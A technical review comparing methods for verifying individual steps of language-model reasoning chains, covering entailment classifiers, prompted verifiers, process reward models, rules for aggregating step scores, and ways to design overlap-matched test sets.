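| Verifier | Attribution, two labels | Attribution, three labels | Logical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model (11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
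| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM (540 billion) | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Always the most common label | 43.2 | 27.5 | 44.4 |

The T5 model's success on attribution is unsurprising, because it was trained on fact-checking datasets built on Wikipedia and REVEAL's evidence is short Wikipedia passages. Its lead over PaLM-2-L is small, and the F1 scores for each label imply that both had a balanced accuracy of about 91%. The T5 model did much worse with three labels, probably because it had learned to output only "entailment" or "no entailment".

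LLM-AggreFact includes steps from REVEAL, but it pairs every claim with a document. This format fits attribution steps but does not accommodate inferences from earlier steps, so a high score on the benchmark is not evidence that a checker can judge logic.

### Opposite biases

On logical steps, the T5 model's macro-F1 was only three points above the 44.4 scored by a program that always answers "correct", and a coin flip would score about 45. But macro-F1 understates the T5 model's performance. The model was biased towards rejecting steps, while the prompted models were biased towards accepting them. When about 80% of the steps are correct, macro-F1 penalizes a verifier much more for rejecting too many steps than for accepting too many.

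The F1 scores for each label show how large the biases were. Out of every 100 logical steps, let x be the number of correct steps that a verifier accepts and y the number of incorrect steps that it rejects. Then

F1(correct) = 2x / (100 + x − y)

F1(incorrect) = 2y / (100 + y − x).

The T5 model's scores of 57.6% and 37.1% give x = 34.4 and y = 14.9. If 80 of the 100 steps are correct, it accepted 43% of the correct steps and caught 75% of the incorrect ones. The same calculation for all five verifiers gives these figures:

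| Verifier | F1, correct steps | F1, incorrect steps | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 57.6 | 37.1 | 43% | 75% | 59% |
| Flan-UL2 | 85.1 | 33.8 | 87% | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-3 | 86.7 | 32.2 | 91% | 26% | 59% |
| Flan-PaLM | 90.2 | 47.1 | 95% | 37% | 66% |
| PaLM-2-L | 90.3 | 64.9 | 88% | 70% | 79% |

The T5 model was therefore about as good as GPT-3 at telling correct from incorrect logical steps, despite scoring 12 points lower on macro-F1. Neither was much better than guessing, and only PaLM-2-L did reasonably well.

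These rates are approximate. The prompted models' scores combine five prompts, and the paper is inconsistent about the share of logical steps that are correct. It reports 80% with the results and 87.5% in the text, while its counts (1,063 of 1,250) work out to 85%. If 85% is correct, the T5 model would have caught nearly every incorrect step, and its balanced accuracy would be about 70%, compared with 60% for GPT-3.

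A different cutoff might have raised the T5 model's macro-F1, much as tuning the cutoff helped the model that Tang and colleagues trained only on ANLI.

The bias towards acceptance also affects judgements of whole chains, and about 80% of the chains are incorrect. When Jacovi and colleagues gave GPT-3 a chain with its evidence and asked for a single verdict, it scored 35.6, worse than always answering "incorrect". When they combined its verdicts on individual steps and failed any chain with a rejected step, it scored 71.9. The same change raised PaLM-2-L's score from 61.9 to 76.4. Judging each step separately gives a lenient verifier several chances to catch an error. Li and colleagues (2023) had earlier used step-by-step judgements in a verifier called DiVeRSe.

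### Why the entailment model did badly on logic

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims doesn't generalize to complex logical structures in unfamiliar domains. This is plausible, but logical steps differ from attribution steps in several ways, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences.

Reasoning steps differ from the examples used to train entailment models in that they often combine several premises. Their subject matter also differs. In one estimation problem, a step divides 25 grams of blood by a density of 0.994 to get a volume of 25.15 cubic centimetres, and examples written about photo captions give a model little practice at this kind of arithmetic.

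The input format may matter just as much. The prompt that Jacovi and colleagues print for logical steps contains the earlier steps and the step to be judged, but leaves out the question. In one example, the question is whether "Yoan Moncada beat the buzzer" is a plausible sentence. The chain states that Moncada is a baseball player and that beating the buzzer is part of basketball, and ends "So the answer is no." Without the question, the earlier steps don't entail that final sentence. Every chain ends by giving its answer, so such endings could make up as many as 1,002 of the 1,250 logical steps. The prompted models could learn from their worked examples that these sentences count as correct, but the T5 model had no such examples.

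The labels may also be more lenient than entailment. The annotators judged whether a step's inference was "consistent with the previous steps", and they could use background knowledge. In an example that Jacovi and colleagues mark as correct, a reasoning chain states that Taco Bell has thousands of restaurants and Roy Rogers fewer than 500, and infers that more people visit Taco Bell. This doesn't strictly follow, because Roy Rogers could have busier restaurants, though most people would accept it. If an entailment model answered "neutral", which is correct by its own definition, it would be scored as wrong against REVEAL's labels.

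All of these differences would make the T5 model more likely to reject correct steps, which was its most common error. Scoring the final-answer sentences separately and adding the question to the premise would show how much of the problem comes from format rather than logic.

### Looking only for contradictions

Other systems give the entailment model an easier job. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, define 18 scores for a chain of reasoning, most of them based on how similar its sentences are to the source or to a reference solution. Only two of the scores use an entailment model, and both look for contradictions:

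self-consistency = 1 − (highest probability that a step contradicts an earlier step)

source consistency = 1 − (highest probability that a step contradicts a source sentence)

Each score compares sentences one pair at a time and uses the worst pair, because one contradiction is enough to spoil an argument. Checking for contradiction avoids rejecting a step merely because it adds something new, but a conclusion that doesn't follow also passes, because it counts as neutral.

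In one of Golovneva and colleagues' examples, Shelley is from Virginia but is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw the fish, and she goes home next Tuesday. Asked whether she is likely to be near the Pacific this weekend, GPT-3 answered no, partly because a city with a famous market "could be anywhere in the world". The market is in Seattle, so the answer is wrong. But an entailment model would find no contradiction between GPT-3's step and the source unless it recognized the market.

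ReCEval, by Prasad and colleagues, also tests for support within a step, but it still uses contradiction to compare a step with earlier conclusions.

### Scoring the premises and the inference separately

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a system that answers science questions by constructing its own argument and scoring each part. For a possible answer H, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model generates premises p₁ to pₖ. The same model then estimates the probability that each premise is true and the probability that the premises together entail H. The argument's score is the product

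s(p₁) × … × s(pₖ) × s(premises entail H).

For example, the premises "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal" should entail that a paperclip is made of metal. The model gives the first premise a score of 0.995 and the inference 0.998. If the second premise also scored 0.995, the argument would score 0.988. If the model's confidence in a premise is low, it can search for further premises that support it, which produces a chain.

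A model needs examples of bad inferences to learn the difference between truth and validity, and the main existing dataset, EntailmentBank, had only good ones. Tafjord and colleagues had an early version of the system argue for wrong answers to EntailmentBank's questions. Crowdworkers then labelled separately whether each premise was true and whether each inference was valid. One argument was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false. This work added 3,391 labelled inferences with multiple premises, a kind that ordinary entailment datasets mostly lack.

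Entailer's arguments seemed clearer than those from an earlier system, Macaw, but they made its answers little or no more accurate. On two sets of science questions, Entailer got 75.2% and 75.4% right when it chose the answer with the best argument, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% when it simply judged each answer directly. For 100 correctly answered questions, human raters thought the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's arguments and 34% of Macaw's. These ratings depend on how well Entailer generated arguments as well as how well it scored them, so they don't show how accurate its entailment scores were.

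Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the system got wrong when it relied on an argument but right when it judged the answers directly. In 47% of them, the reasoning was at fault even though the system had scored it highly. The largest group, 20% of the total, were near-tautologies, where one premise almost repeats the conclusion and a high entailment score is correct. In another 10%, the inference was plainly invalid. For example, the system concluded that new leaves begin to grow in the fall from the premises that old leaves fall then and that new leaves begin to grow.

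### Dropping the steps that fail

If step 3 of a reasoning chain is wrong, a verifier that uses all earlier steps as premises may accept step 4 because it follows from step 3. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which uses only the given facts and the steps that have passed as premises.

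Entailment models give probabilities rather than definite verdicts, so ARES keeps each step as a premise with a probability equal to its entailment score. Suppose, with invented figures, that step 1 scores 0.8. Step 2 scores 0.9 if step 1 is among its premises and 0.1 if it isn't. The score for step 2 is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A chain with k uncertain premises has 2ᵏ combinations of them, too many to check when the chain is long, so ARES samples combinations at random. For a ten-step chain, 265 samples per step are enough to estimate every score to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. In practice, ARES needs only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of model calls, because many samples contain the same premises and can share one call.

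You et al. compared ARES with other ways of choosing premises, using GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model for every method, including ROSCOE and ReCEval. The comparison therefore tests the methods rather than trained entailment classifiers. PRMBench contains mathematical derivations and altered versions of them, and DeltaBench contains long chains of reasoning. You et al. built the other two datasets, one of abstract logical rules and one of recipes, and removed a rule or an ingredient from each problem so that an error would spread through later steps. The figures are macro-F1 scores multiplied by 100.

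| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | Logical rules | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 64.0 | 70.8 | 90.3 | 63.3 |
| All earlier steps as premises | 59.6 | 69.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| Given facts only | 48.4 | 59.4 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| ROSCOE, contradiction with source | 57.0 | 45.3 | 51.1 | 36.1 |
| ROSCOE, contradiction between steps | 48.9 | 57.1 | 43.0 | 48.3 |
| ReCEval, support within a step | 56.8 | 41.6 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
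| ReCEval, contradiction between steps | 46.5 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 36.1 |
| One prompt for the whole chain | 64.3 | 38.1 | 62.8 | 53.0 |

ROSCOE and ReCEval did poorly on all four datasets. You et al. attribute this to comparing sentences in pairs, which can't detect an error that shows up only when several premises are considered together. The datasets may also be unsuitable for ReCEval's test of support within a step, because the test splits each step into premises and a conclusion, and these steps are already single claims. On the logical rules, its macro-recall was exactly 50%, which suggests that it gave nearly every step the same verdict.

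ARES far outperforms the other methods on the data that You and colleagues designed for it. On the other two datasets, it beats using all earlier steps by 4.4 and 0.9 points. On PRMBench, a single prompt for the whole chain did just as well as ARES, although the paper's text says ARES scored best. You and colleagues attribute the smaller leads to errors spreading less in natural chains and to annotators not always marking the later steps as wrong. In choosing between an original derivation and its altered version by average step score, using all earlier steps was right 79% of the time and ARES was right 73% of the time.

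Part of ARES's advantage also comes from how errors are defined. In one example from the logical rules, a chain derives SG from AZ using a nonexistent rule, then derives C6 from SG using an existing one. You et al. count the step to C6 as an error. Under Jacovi et al.'s definition, the step's correctness is undefined because it follows an incorrect logical step. A verifier that accepts the step has correctly judged that C6 follows from SG. Whether it should accept the step depends on whether the user wants to locate the original mistake or know which statements to trust.

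ARES also can't compensate for a weak entailment model. With Qwen3-4B in place of GPT-4o-mini, it dropped to 49.8 on DeltaBench and 51.7 on the recipes, and simpler methods beat it on both.

### Prompted and trained verifiers in 2026

The language models in REVEAL's experiments are long out of date, but *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) provides a newer comparison on similar data. Ten language models answered questions from supplied passages, and human annotators labelled 2,044 steps from 437 of the resulting chains. A step counts as faithful if the passages state it or if it follows from them. The grounding half of the benchmark uses questions that link facts across Wikipedia passages, and the inference half uses logic questions from standardized exams. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.82.

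The table gives F1 scores for separating faithful from unfaithful steps, averaged over the two datasets in each half.

| Verifier | Grounding | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, prompted | 79.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.5 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B, prompted | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 59.2 | 40.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 77.3 | 65.1 | 71.2 |

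The best prompted models no longer show a consistent weakness on inference. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored higher on inference than on grounding, while GPT-5.4 scored higher on grounding. Fine-tuning brought the small Qwen3 model within about four points of GPT-5.4 on grounding but left it more than ten points behind on inference, a pattern similar to the T5 model's on REVEAL. Training a small model on labelled examples seems to teach it to compare a claim with a text more readily than to reason. But none of the models tested is an entailment classifier, so GRACE doesn't show how a newer classifier of that kind would perform.

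Between 44% and 49% of the grounding steps are unfaithful, compared with about 30% of the inference steps. If the F1 score is for the unfaithful class, a checker that rejected every step would score about 63 on grounding and 46 on inference. The lower share of unfaithful inference steps may therefore explain some of the small models' apparent weakness on inference.

The scores also can't be compared with REVEAL's, because the chains were selected differently. For REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues dropped the chains on which people disagreed. Pham, Le and Luu chose chains on which three language models had disagreed, to keep the test difficult. Two of those models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, were also tested as verifiers, and the selection probably lowered their scores.

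The prompt also makes a large difference. It normally lists common types of error, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow. Removing the list lowered Gemma-4-31B's average from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Judging one step at a time instead of the whole chain lowered Gemma's score by ten points but raised Qwen's by one.

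A prompt can also include REVEAL's distinction between attribution and logical steps. The prompt in *SAFE* (2026) has four checks for an attribution step, including whether the passage contradicts the step and whether the passage explicitly contains the fact. A logical step instead has to pass a check of its calculation, comparison or inference.

Pham, Le and Luu also used verifiers trained on GRACE as part of a reward in reinforcement learning. When they rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only for correct answers, its answers improved but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the verifier's score to the reward raised faithfulness to 74.6 and improved the answers further. However, the model used to measure faithfulness, Qwen3.5-27B, had also helped label the verifier's training data. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge instead, the rise was similar, from 64.8 to 74.1.

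*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a classifier that checks a record of the language model's internal computation for signs of error, rather than comparing texts. These signs differ between reasoning tasks, much as FactCC's artificial errors differed from real ones, but a single classifier could learn the signs for several tasks together.

### Formal checks of human reasoning

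Tests of step verifiers treat human judgements as correct, and some use human-written reasoning as a reference. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, used formal logic to check such reasoning in P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems in which people wrote out each step of a derivation and listed the premises it relied on.

The language model o3-mini translated each step into first-order logic. The program Z3 then tested whether the listed premises could all be true while the step was false. If they couldn't, the premises entailed the step. Unlike an entailment model, Z3 doesn't estimate, so mistakes can come only from the formulas it receives.

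Of 386 derivations, 202 passed every check. People didn't necessarily reason badly in the other 184. Z3 tested 1,305 steps and found that the listed premises failed to entail 230, but 191 of those did follow once Ansari and Liza supplied all of the problem's original premises. In one case, a person concluded that some German politician had sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The listed premise was that Heinrich Schmidt had been a member of both, but the fact that he was a German politician was in another premise that wasn't listed.

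Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's own formulas. One human error starts from the premise that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The derivation concludes that it is neither, but the premise rules out only the combination. Mistakes in reasoning therefore caused fewer than one in ten of the 230 failed checks, while incomplete lists of premises caused more than eight in ten.

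The formulas supplied with the problems were less reliable than the human derivations. In 354 of the 763 problems with a true-or-false label and readable formulas, the formal premises did not support the label, so Ansari and Liza excluded these problems before checking any derivations. They also reread 50 steps that had passed the check and found inaccurate translations in 4 of them.

These results complicate any test that uses human derivations as the standard. If a verifier rejected the step about the German politician given only the premise listed for it, the verifier would be right about entailment, but the rejection would count as an error on a benchmark designed on the assumption that the derivation is sound.

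## Which design choices carry over to reasoning steps, and which must change?

Most of a summary checker's design carries over to attribution steps, which state facts to check against evidence. Much less of it suits logical steps, which should follow from earlier steps. A verifier for logical steps must consider several premises at once, raise far fewer false alarms, and use a cutoff and example errors for training that don't come from news summaries. It also needs a different rule for combining scores across a whole chain, and a different kind of test, because an invalid step can reuse more of its premises' words than a valid one.

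Two premises are enough to show this:

1. Every reactor built before 1980 was inspected.
2. Unit 3 was built in 1975.

Suppose premise 1 is "Every reactor built before 1980 was inspected" and premise 2 is "Unit 3 was built before 1980". "Unit 3 was inspected" follows from them, assuming that Unit 3 is a reactor. "Every reactor inspected was built before 1980" doesn't follow, because inspectors may have visited newer reactors too. But the invalid step has more word overlap with a single premise, because premise 1 contains all seven of its words, while neither premise contains more than three of the valid step's four.

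### Choosing the premises

SummaC's matrix of sentence pairs couldn't distinguish the valid step from the invalid one, even with a perfect entailment model. Premise 1 doesn't mention Unit 3 and premise 2 doesn't mention inspections, so neither premise alone entails the valid step. Neither entails the invalid step either, so a perfect model would reject both. A model that relied on overlap would be more likely to accept the invalid step than the valid one.

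A verifier can instead join the premises, as AlignScore does when it compares a claim with a chunk of about 350 words. That chunk would hold most short chains, but it would also include any earlier steps that were wrong or irrelevant. The wrong steps seem to do more harm. In tests by You and colleagues on artificial logic problems, longer chains, through which an error could spread, hurt the methods they compared with ARES more than extra irrelevant rules did. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 89%, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

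Joined premises can also contradict each other. If a chain gives both 1975 and 1985 as the year Unit 3 was built, any conclusion follows in classical logic. Ansari and Liza therefore test whether a step's premises are consistent before they count it as entailed. An entailment model doesn't follow this rule of classical logic, and its verdict on contradictory premises is hard to predict. A news article rarely contradicts itself, so summary checkers could mostly ignore this problem.

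The most precise option is to use only the premises that the step cites. In one of Ansari and Liza's examples, which has the same structure as the reactor example, all monitors in a lab are discounted, LG34 is in the lab, and so LG34 is discounted. The step passes if it cites both premises and fails if it cites only the rule. But people often cite too little, which is why more than one in six of the human-written steps failed this test. Another 48 steps couldn't be tested because they cited an earlier step that was missing from the dataset.

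Rechecking failed steps against all the original premises, as Ansari and Liza did, is a good compromise. A step that passes only the recheck has an incomplete citation, and one that fails both checks probably contains a bad inference. This difference matters to users who want to audit the argument, but not to those who only want to know whether the conclusion holds.

The verifier must first identify the type of step it is checking. "Unit 3 was built in 1975" needs to be checked against a construction record, which a summary checker can do much as it would compare a summary sentence with an article. Jacovi and colleagues also asked language models to sort REVEAL's steps by type. The best, PaLM-2-L, had a macro-F1 of only 64.1, but this probably understates its performance. Only about 1% of the steps were both attribution and logical steps, yet that class counted for a third of the score. A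 model that sorted all the other steps perfectly but never recognized this class would score at most 67.

### Combining the scores of a chain

Suppose a 20-step argument contains the invalid reactor step, and the verifier scores that step 0.04 and the other 19 steps 0.98 each. The table compares this chain with a sound one of the same length and with a five-step chain whose scores are all a little lower.

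| Rule | 20 steps at 0.98 | 19 steps at 0.98, one at 0.04 | 5 steps at 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Geometric mean | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

The mean of the step scores estimates what share of the steps are correct. This is useful for a report with 20 separate findings, where one mistake doesn't affect the other 19. It is the wrong measure for an argument whose conclusion depends on every step, because a mean of 0.93 looks like a pass even when one step has failed.

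The minimum suits that kind of argument if it covers only the steps the conclusion depends on. If the claim about inspected reactors is a side remark, its score of 0.04 shouldn't count against the conclusion about Unit 3. The verifier's mistakes also matter. Even if it had only a 2% chance of mistakenly giving each correct step a low score, about a third of sound 20-step chains would get a low overall score.

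If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole chain is correct. Few verifiers' scores are accurate enough to be read this way, and small inaccuracies compound over many steps. The product also favours short chains. In the table, it ranks the five-step chain above the sound 20-step chain, even though every step in the longer chain has a higher score.

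Most of the evidence on these rules comes from process reward models, which are step verifiers trained mainly on mathematics. Researchers typically sample several solutions to a problem, pick the one that scores best under a given rule, and count how often its final answer is right. Several studies also test a rule that uses only the last step's score.

The best rule for combining step scores depends on whether they measure if each step is correct or estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. An estimate of eventual success at the last step already reflects everything before it, so multiplying the estimates would count the same doubts repeatedly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last step's score worked much better than the product or minimum for verifiers trained on such estimates, but worse than both for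 verifiers trained on step labels from people or language models. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found the last step's score best for a verifier trained on estimated success, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that it did poorly with human step labels.

An entailment score applies to a single step, so the last step's score alone should be a poor guide to the whole chain. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when You et al. chose between original and altered derivations by the final step's score instead of the average, and it fell much further without ARES.

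| Premises for each step | Average of all steps | Final step only |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier steps | 79% correct | 24% correct |
| Only steps that passed (ARES) | 73% correct | 66% correct |

A final step can follow perfectly from a wrong one, so when all earlier steps are used as premises, its score is weak evidence of whether those steps are correct. ARES does better because it lowers the scores of later steps when earlier ones are doubtful. The 24% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many pairs had equal final scores and ties counted as failures.

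The difference between the minimum and the mean is smaller in practice than the 20-step example suggests. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a slight advantage for the mean, but adopts the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images, found the geometric mean best or nearly best among its options. It describes the geometric mean as sensitive to any low-scoring step, but in a 20-step chain the sensitivity is mild (0.84 in the table). In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last-step rule and the product were within a point of each other on average for three small language models.

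These studies measure ranking, where the mean has an advantage because an occasional false alarm has little effect on it. Deciding whether to trust a particular chain is a different task, and final-answer accuracy is a poor measure of it because flawed reasoning can reach the right answer.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested how often each rule's choice of solution changes when a solution loses a step. For each mathematics problem, he took a pool of 32 solutions, deleted a step from one of them, scored the shortened version and put it in the pool in place of another solution. On average across seven verifiers and two problem sets, the product's choice changed more often than the geometric mean's by 9.6 percentage points, than the minimum's by 10.1 and than the last-step rule's by 12.7.

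Arithmetic explains at least part of this. Deleting a step with a score of 0.9 raises the product by 11% if the other scores stay the same, but it leaves the minimum unchanged unless that step was the weakest. But the other scores shouldn't always stay the same. Without "Unit 3 was built in 1975", the step "Unit 3 was inspected" loses its support, so a good verifier should lower its score.

In Zheng's results with a verifier from the Qwen family and unedited solutions, the product picked correct answers about as often as the geometric mean. The two rules chose different solutions for 121 of 500 school-level problems, but each got 447 right. On 500 harder problems, they chose different solutions 216 times, and the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. The Qwen verifier's choices were also fairly stable under both rules, and the difference after a deletion was only one or two points.

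### How step errors add up

A balanced accuracy that seems respectable for summaries would be poor for chains. SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% on its benchmark. Suppose a step verifier were right 74.4% of the time on both correct and incorrect steps, with independent errors. The chance that it would accept every step of a valid ten-step chain is

0.744¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If 20% of steps are bad, then out of 1,000 steps the checker would flag 149 of the 200 bad ones and 205 of the 800 good ones, so only 42% of its flags would be correct.

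This calculation is only illustrative. Laban and colleagues measured the 74.4% on whole summaries, with a separate cutoff for each dataset, so it is not an estimate of accuracy on reasoning steps. Errors on different steps are also unlikely to be independent. A verifier that misreads "Unit 3" may misjudge every step that mentions it, and if errors cluster like this, more than 5% of valid chains will pass with no step wrongly flagged.

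The same verifier would reject 98% of ten-step chains with one bad step, but also 95% of valid ones. Its balanced accuracy on whole chains would be about 52%, hardly better than guessing.

Higher balanced accuracy on steps doesn't guarantee better verdicts on chains. The table compares this verifier with a hypothetical one that flags steps much less readily.

| | Even errors | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
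| Correct steps accepted | 74.4% | 98% |
| Bad steps caught | 74.4% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy on steps | 74.4% | 69% |
| Correct flags, if 20% of steps are bad | 42% | 83% |
| Valid ten-step chains accepted | 5% | 82% |
| Ten-step chains with one bad step rejected | 98% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy on chains | 52% | 66% |

The cautious verifier does worse on single steps but much better on chains. It still misses half of the flawed chains, so it wouldn't be good enough where an undetected error is dangerous. To accept 90% of valid ten-step chains, a verifier has to accept about 99% of correct steps.

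Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also warn, in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, that a verifier's accuracy on a whole argument could fall exponentially with the argument's length. The best model they tested, GPT-4, judged 87.7% of single reasoning steps correctly. If it accepted each correct step at that rate, and its errors were independent, it would accept 27% of valid ten-step chains. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same calculation applies to any verifier.

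### Cutoffs and learned weights

A cutoff tuned on news summaries depends on the scores that supported sentences usually get in those summaries. CNN/DailyMail summaries needed higher cutoffs than BBC summaries because they copy more from their articles, and reasoning steps may differ from both. If an entailment model gives "Unit 3 was inspected" a score of 0.6 and the reversed rule 0.3, it has ranked the two steps correctly, but a cutoff of 0.8 tuned on news summaries would reject both.

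You et al. set a new cutoff for each of their datasets. They used one-fifth of the examples to choose it, trying every score that occurred there and keeping the one with the highest macro-F1, then tested it on the remaining four-fifths. They did this five times, using a different fifth each time. A developer could do the same with a modest number of labelled steps. Attribution and logical steps probably need separate cutoffs, since the T5 entailment model in the REVEAL test handled attribution well but rejected far too many correct inferences.

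SummaC-Conv also learned its weights from news articles, and it applies them to counts of source sentences. Articles in the FactCC test set average 33 sentences, so the counts for a summary sentence add up to about 33. For a reasoning step with two premises, they add up to two. There is no particular reason to expect weights learned from full-length articles to work for such short inputs. The zero-shot version avoids this problem because it has no weights to learn.

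### Errors to train on

FactCC's method of swapping names and numbers would turn "Unit 3 was inspected" into "Unit 4 was inspected". Training a verifier on such errors is useful because models do copy details wrongly. But the reversed rule about inspected reactors contains no wrong detail, only wrong logic, so a verifier could learn to catch every swap without learning to reject that rule.

Swaps can also produce wrong labels. Changing premise 1 to "Every reactor built before 1970 was inspected" alters a number, so FactCC's program would label the result "inconsistent". But the new sentence follows from the original, because every reactor built before 1970 was also built before 1980. A news summary that changed a date like this would nearly always be wrong.

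Models' own reasoning mistakes are a better source of incorrect examples than swaps made by a program. Tafjord and colleagues took theirs from a system's arguments for wrong answers. Three crowdworkers judged each of 3,673 arguments, and three more judged it if the first three reached no majority. Paying crowdworkers costs much more than running a program, but their judgments separate bad inferences from false premises, which swaps can't do.

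It takes less work to change a premise and keep the step as it is, much as MiniCheck's generator changes the document instead of the claim. If the premise that Unit 3 was built in 1975 is changed to say 1985, the step "Unit 3 was inspected" no longer follows.

### A test that matches overlap

The same edit can produce test pairs whose valid and invalid versions have equal overlap. In the table, overlap is the share of the step's words found in the single premise that contains the most of them.

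| Rule | Unit 3 built in | Step | Follows? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor built before 1980 was inspected | 1975 | Unit 3 was inspected | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Every reactor built before 1980 was inspected | 1985 | Unit 3 was inspected | No | 3 of 4 |
| Every reactor inspected was built before 1980 | 1975 | Unit 3 was inspected | No | 3 of 4 |
| Every reactor built before 1980 was inspected | 1975 | Every reactor inspected was built before 1980 | No | 7 of 7 |
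| No reactor was inspected unless it was built before 1980 | 1975 | Every reactor inspected was built before 1980 | Yes | 6 of 7 |

The valid and invalid steps should match on more than one measure of overlap. The joined premises contain every word of both original steps, so counting single words can't tell the steps apart. Counting pairs of adjacent words does distinguish them, because the premises contain all three of the valid step's pairs but only four of the invalid step's six. Changing the date from 1975 to 1985 leaves all these measures the same.

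The test should measure accuracy on valid and invalid steps separately, because a verifier that rejects everything gets all the invalid ones right. It should also measure how often the verifier judges both steps in a pair correctly, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. About 400 pairs would be enough to estimate the verifier's rate to within five percentage points.

The verifier's results should be reported alongside those of an overlap-only baseline. On well-matched pairs, the baseline's AUC should be close to 0.5. A higher AUC means the matching has failed, so a verifier could succeed without checking the logic. A second baseline that receives only the step would show whether the step's wording is enough to predict the label. The examples also need varied wording, since models trained on the HANS sentence pairs may have partly learned the dataset's templates.

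### Existing datasets

The nearest published equivalent seems to be FALLACIES, which Hong and colleagues built from 232 types of fallacy. GPT-4 drafted faulty steps for each type. Experts revised these steps, then corrected each one with the smallest possible change to make a matching correct step. The dataset has ten faulty and ten correct steps per type, 4,640 in total, all with explicit premises.

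Even a small correction to a faulty step can change how many of the conclusion's words appear in a premise, and Hong and colleagues don't report this overlap. One faulty step starts from the rule that with a pinna (the outer ear) you can hear, adds that you have no pinna, and concludes "you cannot hear". The correction changes the rule to say that without a pinna you cannot hear, so the best-matching premise contains all three words of the conclusion instead of two. In another pair, the faulty conclusion is that grebos (the text's word, perhaps meant for the birds called grebes) cause floods, and the correct one is that they can be seen during floods. This correction lowers the overlap from two-thirds to a half. GPT-4 rejected both the faulty and the correct version of the grebo step.

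Most models did worse on formal fallacies, where the structure is invalid, than on informal ones, where the content is at fault. The reversed reactor rule is a formal fallacy. GPT-3.5 got 74.1% of the formal group and 87.9% of the informal group right, while GPT-4 got about 88% and 87%. These accuracies combine faulty and correct steps, so they don't show whether a model tended to accept or reject steps.

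Other datasets have some of the necessary features:

- *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (2023) has two-premise deductions in 14 categories, with altered versions in which premises are negated, false, irrelevant or wrongly quantified. Changing "all" to "some" barely affects overlap, but an irrelevant premise usually lowers it, and irrelevant premises are the most common alteration.
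- *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) has 10,000 items, each with four photo captions as premises. Its development set also has labels for each caption separately, which shows whether a conclusion needs several premises.
- *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024) combines ten datasets with an emphasis on premises of several sentences, partly because single-sentence premises may encourage shortcuts.

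The caption dataset limits word overlap instead of matching it. At most half of a hypothesis's words, not counting common ones such as "was", may appear in the premises. This limit removes easy entailments, but it would also exclude both reactor steps, including the invalid one, where high overlap is misleading.

### What counts as valid

Designers must also decide how strict the labels should be. "Unit 3 was inspected" follows only if Unit 3 is a reactor, which neither premise states. Nearly everyone would accept the step anyway, but a strict logician would call it invalid as written.

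*BaRDa* (2023), a dataset of reasoning steps with several premises, counts a step as valid if a person who accepted the premises would reasonably draw the conclusion. It labels truth separately, so it is valid to conclude that magnets can pick up pencils from the premises that magnets pick up wooden objects and pencils are made of wood, even though the first premise is false.

Giving each reasoning step two labels, one for formal validity and one for whether people would accept it in everyday contexts, would keep more information than a single label. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) labels its 200 inferences this way. Each has only one premise, but the same labels would work for steps with several.

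*Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021) makes finer distinctions, with categories that include arguments missing a plausible premise and arguments with a logical error, such as reversing an implication. The step about Unit 3 is missing a premise, and the claim about inspected reactors has a logical error. If a verifier rejected both, these labels would show that rejecting the first was a matter of strictness and rejecting the second was correct.
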